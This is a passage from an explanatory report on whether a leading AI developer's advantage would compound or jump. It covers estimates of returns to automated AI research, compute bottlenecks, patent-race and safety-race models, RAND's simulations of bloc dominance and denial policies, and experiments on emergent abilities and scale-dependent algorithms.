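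Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes successfully half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute, and calculates capability returns of 3.45.

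Both results are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, so he warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate also assumes that test tasks represent real research and, as a simplification, that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

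He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Its growth rate is also the largest unknown, because the sources disagree about it by a factor of more than ten. Learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

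Tadepalli's model includes the compute used to run AI researchers but not the compute needed to train new models or test ideas, so his 49% doesn't account for the possibility that a shortage of compute for either could stop an explosion.

### Feedback through software and through money

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces each loop by which AI progress can lead to more AI progress. The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its elasticities.

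In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop must be to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. In the past, efficiency has doubled roughly once for each doubling of research effort, so a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. That is an increase of about 15% per point.

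Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. They started with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since early 2025. They think the survey answer is very likely too high. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, so the figure for the latest models could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

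This is compatible with Tadepalli's result. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if capability and efficiency kept improving at their recent rates. The two papers don't independently confirm that the returns are close to 1, because they rely partly on the same measurement of algorithmic progress and on similar figures for staff growth.

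Better models also earn money, which buys more chips and data. To include this, Cunningham and colleagues build a matrix whose rows are the inputs to research that accumulate, rather than developers as in Burtsev's matrix. These inputs are algorithmic efficiency, data, and the compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% increase in one input raises the rate at which another accumulates. Acceleration sustains itself if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

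The strengths of the software loop and the economic loops in effect add up. A figure of 9% against the required 15% gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the economic loops, which they expect to be slower, and their negative verdict covers only the software loop. But they note that the same equations can describe a single company whose revenue pays for its compute, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening. A leader could stay ahead through this ordinary compounding, even without an explosion in software.

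They also show how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls only by about half, because the other process needs as much as before. Such a spurt might look to an outsider like the start of an explosion. The first developer to have one would gain a lead, but the feedback would then weaken until AI could also improve the second process.

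### The dispute over compute

Eth and Davidson's result depends on whether more AI researchers can make faster progress with the same chips. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If clever experimental design can make up for a shortage of compute, research labor and compute are substitutes, and the feedback can continue. If every idea needs a large test run, they are complements, and a developer with a million AI researchers would have most of them waiting for chips.

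Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they examined how the companies changed their mix of compute and labour. Their first calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that the two are substitutes. If this estimate is right, the condition for an intelligence explosion is the one Eth and Davidson use.

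Their second calculation counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Because frontier models have grown so quickly, such experiments have become more expensive even as compute has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If its true value is near zero, compute and labour are almost perfect complements, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

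The data aren't enough to tell which of the two is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with final training runs taking only 10% of research and development compute and experiments taking the rest.

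A shortage of compute can also weaken the feedback without stopping it. If compute contributes two thirds of research output, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only 26%, and returns of 1.9 would shrink to about 0.6. An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article gives compute roughly the same weight and also puts the returns below 1.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can support more experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase what a developer can do in its experiments and in its final training run by the same proportion, so the number of experiments it can run at the frontier's scale doesn't change. To get around this, developers would have to learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very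 small scales and might get better at it, but that nobody knows how much better.

Compute may also limit how much a developer gains from a discovery after making it. Tadepalli reports a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The study attributed a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 mostly to changes whose benefits depend on scale, and a factor of about 2.6 to changes that help equally at any size. If future algorithms are similar, a developer with fixed compute will eventually run out of gains it can use. Cunningham and colleagues offer the less discouraging explanation that companies looked for methods that work at large scale because they were building larger models. Companies short of compute might look for other kinds of methods.

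Randomly assigning amounts of labour and compute to research teams would provide much better evidence. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### From the tipping point to a lead

If two developers share nothing, the level of returns above which research accelerates is also the level above which the gap between them widens. Suppose both have fully automated their research, one is three months ahead, and the leader's next doubling of efficiency will take six months. With returns of 1.2, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the other's rises from 1.4 to 2.4 in three years and 8.5 in four. With returns of 0.8, it falls from 1.5 to 1.2 in three years. The follower stays three months behind in both cases. With the higher returns, the leader pulls ahead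 because its greater efficiency speeds up its research, but with the lower returns its lead shrinks because it has already used up more of the easy ideas.

Real developers share a lot, which affects the estimates as well as the gap between developers. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency comes from progress across the whole field, including many models that anyone can download, but he divides it by the growth in staff at individual companies. A developer that cut itself off from the field would have to make all of that progress alone. Its returns could be well below 1.07, just as each developer in the example above had a reproduction number of 0.7 while the pair had 1.1. No published estimate separates a single developer's returns from those of the field.

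Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large gaps in capability and power. This is plausible if the returns are above 1 and little of what a company learns leaks out, but their model has no rival developers, so the warning doesn't follow from the equations. Burtsev's model includes rivals, but they don't react to one another. A follower can't decide to copy the leader, buy more chips or give up, and the leader can't use its extra revenue to outbid the follower for researchers.

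Compute could matter more than any of this. If chips and AI labour are complements, being the first to automate research brings only a limited advantage, and a follower with more chips might overtake the leader. To illustrate the constraint, Burtsev simulates a case in which superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute as AGI. A developer with eight times the compute it needs for AGI makes the transition without delay, but one with only twice as much has to wait for new data centres. The lead would then depend on who could pay for them.

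## Mathematical models of a leader and its followers

Since about 1980, economists have studied firms that, unlike Burtsev's developers, react to one another. Most of this work models patent races, in which several firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes most of the reward. A patent race resembles a threshold dynamic because so much depends on who makes the discovery first. Other models are closer to compounding, because firms keep investing indefinitely, though the leader may or may not invest more than the rest.

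### When a tiny lead is enough

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions in which the follower gives up at once, however small the leader's head start, whereas economists usually expect a close race to be hard fought. In their starting model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends only on how long it has been doing research, and neither firm can work faster than the other. The follower could still win by luck. One firm alone would profit from the research, but if both stayed until the end, each would lose money on average.

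A simplified example shows why the follower quits. Suppose the discovery is worth $100 million, finding it costs each firm $60 million, and the two firms have roughly equal chances if both stay. Each expects to win $50 million and pay $60 million. Once a firm has spent $10 million, it has only $50 million left to pay, so it expects to break even from there and will stay. The leader reaches this point slightly before the follower. The follower still expects a small loss at that moment and knows the leader will stay, so it does better to quit. Both firms can work this out on the first day, so the follower never starts.

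The follower quits even though its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it may stay if it can leapfrog the leader. Suppose the research has two stages, and finishing the first depends partly on luck. A follower that finishes the first stage early becomes the favourite, and the former leader may then drop out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower leaves immediately, stays for a limited time, or keeps going unless the leader finishes the first stage soon enough.

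The follower also stays in the race if each firm learns of the other's spending only after a delay, because it can spend heavily and catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks towards zero, a tiny head start again becomes enough to win. Between these extremes, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the followers drop out once one firm is far enough ahead.

Frontier AI fits the leapfrogging models better than the starting model. Developers can change how much they spend, they see much of one another's progress only when an AI system is released, and building a better system takes many separate discoveries. Several developers can also sell their systems at the same time, so coming second still has value. But a developer might behave more like the discouraged follower if it believed that automating AI research was the last stage, that the first to do so would take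 nearly everything, and that it could not get there first.

### How hard leaders and followers try

Most followers in these models don't quit immediately, so the gap depends on how much effort each side makes. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, similarly found that the leader in a two-stage race works harder and that both firms increase their efforts if the follower catches up. A leader can therefore extend its lead by working harder, even if being ahead doesn't make its research more productive.

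Competition need not affect the leader's effort. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which uses an earlier model without random discovery, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A rival changes the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

Laboratory experiments in which people play the firms give these models mixed support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as they progress. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) did find that average effort was highest among tied players. The evidence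 that people try hardest in a close race is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that leaders outwork followers.

Experience can also make a leader complacent. *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (Steinmetz 2008) presents a model in which the leader's research effort rises with its lead because it wants to avoid future competition. When firms also accumulate knowledge by doing research, leaders instead tend to put in less effort.

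Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, examined when a firm with lower costs or better products will extend its lead by investing. It may do so because it has more customers. If a leader serves ten million customers and a follower serves five million, a discovery that saves a dollar per customer is worth twice as much to the leader. The leader then has reason to invest more, and that investment lowers its costs further and wins it more customers.

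This cycle can fail if the leader's investments achieve less than the follower's, for example because copying an advance is cheaper than making one. Raman and colleagues' model of AI leaderboards has the same feature. According to Athey and Schmutzler, the cycle can also fail when more than two firms compete and care enough about distant profits. Early leads don't always last in real markets either. IBM began with advantages of this kind but lost its initial dominance of personal computers during the 1980s.

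### Leads and caution

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets competitors choose how careful to be, whereas in the models so far they chose only how much to invest. Each team building AI has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.3, its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team would be as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

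When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. A more cautious leader would tempt the follower to cut its own safety and overtake. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, the limit is 0.2. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5, because the follower would rather see a fairly safe rival win than win recklessly itself. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be fully cautious.

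A close race for a decisive prize therefore leaves the least room for caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams learn about one another's skill. The second result complicates the case for openness between rivals, since a leader that knows its lead is small also knows that too much caution could lose it the race. But the model covers only a single race, and it doesn't include the possibility that competitors inspect one another's safety measures or agree to slow down together.

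### RAND's model of a growing lead

The patent-race models describe choices in detail and technology rather simply. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models technology in more detail but includes no strategic decisions. Its two competitors are economic blocs, such as countries or alliances, and each bloc's technology, use of AI, hardware and income all feed back on one another. In the model, AI can do all the work that people do.

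Sytsma follows three gaps between the blocs, all measured in logarithms. The technology gap, T, is the difference in how capable their AI is. The deployment gap, D, is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap, H, is the difference in the infrastructure available to run it. The leader starts with outside advantages that last for between three months and two years and then fade. From then on, in slightly simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

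dT/dt = aT + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ρT + bD − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = μY + cH

The numbers a, b and c are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself, so a is the gap growth rate k for technology alone. Using AI widely produces data and experience, and β measures how much these improve the technology. ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The income gap, Y, pays for more hardware at a rate of μ, and τ measures how strongly a shortage of hardware limits deployment.

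The first feedback loop is what Sytsma calls the development flywheel: deployment improves technology, which increases deployment. If hardware is plentiful and a and b are both negative, technology and deployment gaps would each close if they didn't affect each other. Together they widen if

βρ > ab.

In Sytsma's flywheel example, β and ρ are both 0.9 and a and b are both −0.2, so the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04. Each gap alone would shrink at 20% a year, but together they eventually grow at 70% a year. In his "scaling wall" example, where progress from larger models has stalled and advantages fade quickly, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the gaps close.

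This condition no longer applies when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. A second loop then takes over, in which income buys hardware, hardware permits more deployment, deployment improves technology, and better technology raises income. If capital can also move quickly to where it is most productive, gaps that would otherwise close now widen if

βμ > a(c + μ).

The table gives the long-run growth rates implied by the values in Sytsma's four main examples. A positive rate means that the gaps in logarithms widen.

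| Example | Yearly growth, hardware plentiful | Yearly growth, hardware short |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | +0.70 | +0.15 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.14 | +0.20 |

In the stable-gap example, the flywheel would widen the lead if it had enough hardware, but the shortage makes the lead shrink very slowly instead. In the flywheel example, the gap still grows, but it takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. Hardware has the opposite effect in the explosion example, because that bloc invests so much of its income in new infrastructure that its hardware advantage compounds. A hardware shortage can therefore hold a leader back or protect its lead, depending on who can afford more hardware.

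### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values, four lengths of head start and two speeds at which capital adjusts. About 20% of the runs converged. In 2,024 runs, or 51%, the income gap had reached a hundredfold by year 20, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26% faster each year. In 96% of those runs, a was positive, meaning that technology was self-reinforcing.

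The remaining 28% of runs were formally divergent, but their average income gap was only 1.3 after 20 years, too small to call dominance, at least within the period simulated. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not make convergence less common. When capital adjusted quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, while the share that converged stayed near 20%. One would expect this if the feedbacks determine whether the gap widens or closes and the initial lead determines how large it gets.

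The 51% can't be read as a probability, however, because most of the divergence follows from the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws assumed that a technology lead would reinforce itself. Given his other ranges, every such draw is unstable.

The model is more informative about how this assumption changes the results than about the overall frequency of a hundredfold gap. In about 2,500 of the 4,000 draws, *a* would have been positive, and 78% of those draws reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 others. Someone who thought self-reinforcing technology had a 10% chance, and otherwise accepted Sytsma's ranges, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases.

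The ranges for learning and deployment are generous too. Sytsma drew β and ρ between 0 and 1 because no evidence exists for either. About two thirds of such pairs have a product larger than the strongest damping in his ranges, so the flywheel would usually widen the gap if hardware were unlimited. Yet only two runs reached a hundredfold gap through the flywheel alone, compared with 80 through reinvestment in hardware, because a shortage of hardware generally limited deployment before the flywheel could widen the gap that far.

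### Acting against a leader

Sytsma then asked whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. He tested "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure, and "ecosystem containment", which limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

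| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | Self-reinforcing technology | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it wasn't. The second column is based on only about 82 runs, so a single run changes its percentages by more than one percentage point.

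The size of each policy's effect is also an assumption. Strong denial lowers a by 0.06 and weakens several other feedbacks. Since positive values of a range up to 0.50, this would remove self-reinforcement for only the lowest 12% of those values. A follower that could reduce a by 0.3 would do much better, but Sytsma has no evidence about how much real policies would reduce it. The simulations give a good reason to identify the mechanism before choosing a policy, because slowing hardware purchases does little to stop technology that improves itself.

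In his essay, Sytsma reports that weaker action taken earlier consistently worked better than stronger action taken later. The results support this less clearly than he suggests. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time when it began early, twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. In the other cases, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap, stronger denial raised the success rate from 30% to 93%. Early action is especially valuable when the follower can take only weak measures or when technology reinforces itself.

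### From blocs to companies

The feedback loops apply to companies more easily than the numbers do. A developer can spend revenue on chips and learn from its customers much as a bloc can, and a shortage of chips can stop either from serving more users. But a company can raise money from investors long before it has the income to pay for its hardware. Sytsma ties hardware spending to income and bases the upper limit on a mobilisation of about 10% of national output. That limit has no obvious equivalent for a start-up whose backers expect large future profits.

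Companies in the same country also share suppliers, researchers and often customers, so their leads may erode faster than leads between rival blocs, especially when staff move or customers can easily switch models. A trailing company can't impose export controls on its competitor, though it can complain to regulators or seek a partner with more chips. It can also go bankrupt or be bought, whereas the follower in Sytsma's model never stops competing.

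The hundredfold benchmark also doesn't suit companies, because a company can easily have a hundred times the revenue of a smaller firm in its industry, while the same gap in income per person between two countries would be extraordinary. Whether the feedback is positive or negative and whether the follower can finance its next model are more useful tests than a fixed ratio of incomes.

### Whether small budgets catch up

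The reinvestment loop depends on extra hardware continuing to benefit the leader. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that these benefits eventually fade. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that spends only $1,000 on each model. Each year, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows almost fourfold a year, and the leader's grows fourteenfold.

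Their measure of performance is validation loss, or prediction error. More compute reduces the loss, but each further reduction needs a larger multiple of compute. If both developers start level, the difference between their losses peaks after just over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the leader has over 300,000 times as much compute, but its advantage in loss is less than half its peak. With an older estimate of the benefits of scale, the peak comes after about ten years.

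Gaps shrink even faster between people who only run models than between those who train them, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly. But Gundlach and colleagues describe their data on training budgets as inconclusive. They also doubt that the argument covers models trained on their own practice or on synthetic data. Models that imitate human text all approach the same limit, but a model that generates its own new problems may keep learning.

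Fogelson and colleagues identified which performance measures produce this kind of convergence. They call a measure "meek" if the difference between two developers eventually approaches zero, even when one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more compute never lowers the score. A score out of 100 is an example, because both developers' scores approach the same ceiling.

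A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming it grows smoothly enough. When two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the logarithm of each grows linearly. The ratio of those logarithms approaches a constant, so taking the logarithm again leaves a difference that approaches a nonzero constant. On a measure that grows more slowly, the gap between the developers shrinks to zero. Most familiar measures without a ceiling grow much faster, and on those the leader keeps an advantage.

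Whether a developer with more compute keeps its lead can depend on how performance is measured. In chess, the strongest engines may keep improving against one another indefinitely, so the developer with more compute stays ahead in playing strength. But a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the developer's lead in the chance of beating a human has practically disappeared.

Measures of AI models can disagree in the same way. A programmer who needs a one-hour task done correctly will eventually find little difference between an expensive model and a cheaper one, because neither can succeed more than 100% of the time, but one who wants to delegate the longest possible task may keep benefiting from the expensive model. The value of reliability also has no ceiling if each halving of the error rate is equally valuable. Under one common scaling law, halving the error takes about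 90 times as much training compute.

The abilities that matter for compounding are those that bring the leader more revenue or faster research. If most customers need only a fixed level of performance, the leader's extra spending will eventually stop paying for itself. If they want models to do longer and harder tasks, or if doing longer tasks speeds up the leader's own research, the advantage can keep growing. When a contract always goes to the best model, the leader keeps its reward even if its model is only very slightly better.

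Fogelson and colleagues assume that all developers share the same progress in algorithms and hardware. Secrecy could slow the meek developers considerably, but they would still catch up eventually on measures with a ceiling if some shared progress continued. For the same reason, restricting a rival's compute can delay it from developing a dangerous ability that matters only up to a fixed level, but can't prevent it permanently. Because the gap grows before it shrinks, a leader could still do a great deal with its advantage in the meantime.

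### How the competition would differ

A threshold rewards developers for spending before anyone crosses it, especially if the first to cross can stop others from following. Developers that are nearly level would have reason to spend heavily and take risks as they approached the threshold. Uncertainty about where it lies could make them start earlier, but it could also keep followers in the race, since the follower in Fudenberg's starting model quits only because it can foresee the result. If advantages compound, there is no deadline for investing, but early spending has longer to earn returns, so a company would try to secure customers, chips and electricity long before anyone had a clearly superior model.

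Secrecy would also serve different purposes in the two cases. In a race to a threshold, a leader benefits if rivals know it is ahead and give up, but it still wants to hide its methods. A company that claims its competitors will never catch up may be partly trying to discourage them or their investors. A follower with a promising shortcut has more reason to stay quiet until the leader can't respond. *Preemption Games with Private Information* analyses races in which firms hide their progress and finds that stronger patent rights don't necessarily lead them to disclose more. Under compounding, a leader can hide its methods but has to sell its products to earn money and learn from users, which lets followers imitate or distil them.

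Followers would probably drop out of a threshold race differently than they would if the leader's advantage compounded. If the winner of a threshold race takes everything, a follower should quit as soon as it has no prospect of becoming the favourite, even if it has plenty of money. If the second to cross gets the same abilities a few months later, quitting makes much less sense. A compounding lead drives followers out more gradually, until their revenue and investment no longer cover the cost of another competitive model. They might instead stop competing at the frontier and sell cheaper models to customers who don't need the best.

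A follower could leapfrog the leader in either case, but would need different resources in each. In a race with several stages, one lucky discovery may be enough to reverse the order. Against a compounding leader, a discovery must also make up for the leader's larger income and stock of hardware, unless it makes much of that hardware unnecessary. A wealthy company entering from another industry could have the money but still lack the discovery. In Burtsev's example, two developers learn from each other, which could also speed up the whole industry while closing the gap between its members.

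Governments, customers and other outsiders would have much less time to respond to a jump than to compounding. In the earlier example of two developers, compounding at k = 0.5 took 2.8 years to open a gap that a jump opened in three months. In Sytsma's simulations, the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap took a median of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some runs with it took only three.

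Outsiders have less time than those years suggest if they wait for a large gap before acting. If the ratio starts at 1.41 and k stays at 0.5, the gap takes 3.1 years to reach fivefold and only 2.1 more to reach a hundredfold. If k is 0.1, the same two periods last about 15 and 11 years. For any positive k, about three fifths of the time to a hundredfold gap has passed when the gap reaches fivefold.

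## Experiments on sudden abilities and on AI's help with research

The models in the previous two sections depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, including how abruptly AI gains new abilities, who benefits most from better algorithms, and how much AI speeds up research. Researchers have begun to run experiments on all three. Experiments can isolate a cause, which history and surveys rarely can. But most of these experiments used tiny AI models, a few dozen people, or one narrow task, and frontier developers work under very different conditions.

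### Jumps and how people score them

A threshold dynamic is more plausible if AI models can gain important abilities abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, the developer with the largest model might be the only one with an ability that its rivals had not expected.

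The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. When adding numbers, for example, models got more and more of the digits right as they grew, according to Quanta Magazine. A score that counts only perfect answers hides this gradual improvement.

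Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the model's success on each step is independent of the others, and the answer counts only if all 50 are right. At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% accuracy, it is 60.5%.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 of 50 | 0.5% |
| 93% | 46.5 of 50 | 2.7% |
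| 96% | 48 of 50 | 13.0% |
| 99% | 49.5 of 50 | 60.5% |

The model improved by the same three points each time, but someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly near the end.

But customers often judge work by the same strict standard, because a single error can crash a program or invalidate a proof even if the rest is correct. If one developer's model gets 96% of steps right and a rival's gets 99%, the rival's model finishes the 50-step task almost five times as often. A smooth gain in accuracy can therefore still produce a sudden practical advantage, though it lasts only until the first developer's model reaches 99% too.

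*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the length of task a model can complete. If steps succeed or fail independently, a model that is 96% accurate on each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 17 steps. At 99% accuracy, the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to nearly 700. Two models that look almost equal on short questions can therefore perform very differently on long tasks. This fits a threshold dynamic if one particular length matters, such as the length of a typical research project. It fits compounding equally well, because each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, so an agent that checks its own work could do better.

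*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, since researchers also see sharp transitions on continuous measures and inside the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once a model's prediction error in training had fallen to a certain level. That threshold remained with continuous scores.

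Two recent sets of experiments help explain how progress can be both smooth and sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of various sizes to add long numbers, using hundreds of different random starting points for each size. At many sizes, some models learned to add numbers longer than any they had been trained on, others failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, and a researcher who trains only one model of each size will usually see that switch.

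Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions learned to answer in the required format, while others almost never used it. A model three times as large learned the format every time. The split remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, so scoring alone can't explain it.

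Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden abilities in language models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each. One test required models to continue a repeated sequence. This ability appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. It appeared in all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs of smaller models never developed it. The researchers traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to predicting the next one. When they copied these patterns from just after the jump into a version of the model saved just before it, they recovered most of the ability.

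Abilities can therefore arrive suddenly in a single model, which favours a threshold dynamic, but the model size at which they arrive is partly a matter of luck, so the leader won't always cross a threshold first. Suppose a leader's larger model has an 80% chance of learning some ability and a follower's smaller one has a 40% chance. The leader alone would get it 48% of the time, and the follower alone 8%.

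The abilities in these experiments were also simple, such as copying, adding and following a format, and the models were at least hundreds of times smaller than frontier models. Nobody can afford to train eighty frontier models to find out whether the ability to do research appears in the same way. Research draws on many abilities, and if each jumps at a different time, overall research ability may still improve fairly smoothly.

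### Algorithms that pay more at scale

The mathematical argument that small developers could catch up depended on the assumption that better algorithms help everyone equally. Some of the same researchers have since found evidence against that assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

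Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Their benefits also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but using the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models.

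They then trained models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it largely replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas the later refinements gave about the same benefit at every size they tested.

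These results, extrapolated to a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, the figure Tadepalli used. Most of the gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, and some from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Together these two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with roughly a millionth of that budget, the same decade of algorithmic progress might have produced only a 20-fold gain.

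Publishing an algorithm usually helps followers catch up, but it widens the gap when developers with more compute gain more from it. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower. If a published algorithm makes both twice as efficient, the leader's effective advantage is still tenfold. If it instead makes the leader ten times as efficient and the follower only twice, the advantage becomes fiftyfold.

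The effect is much weaker between developers with similar amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the modern design's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year as training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute advantage now is equivalent to a 22-fold advantage with LSTMs, but a twofold advantage is equivalent to only a 2.5-fold one. A follower that obtains the same compute gets the same benefit. Scale-dependent algorithms therefore support compounding only if the leader can keep buying more compute than its rivals.

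They may also make it harder for a small developer to find the next important algorithm. An idea that helps greatly at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so a developer that can't afford large tests might discard it.

The results also provide some support for thresholds. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so progress came more from one rare discovery than from steady small improvements. A developer that made the next such discovery and kept it secret would immediately pull ahead, and by more if it already had a lot of compute.

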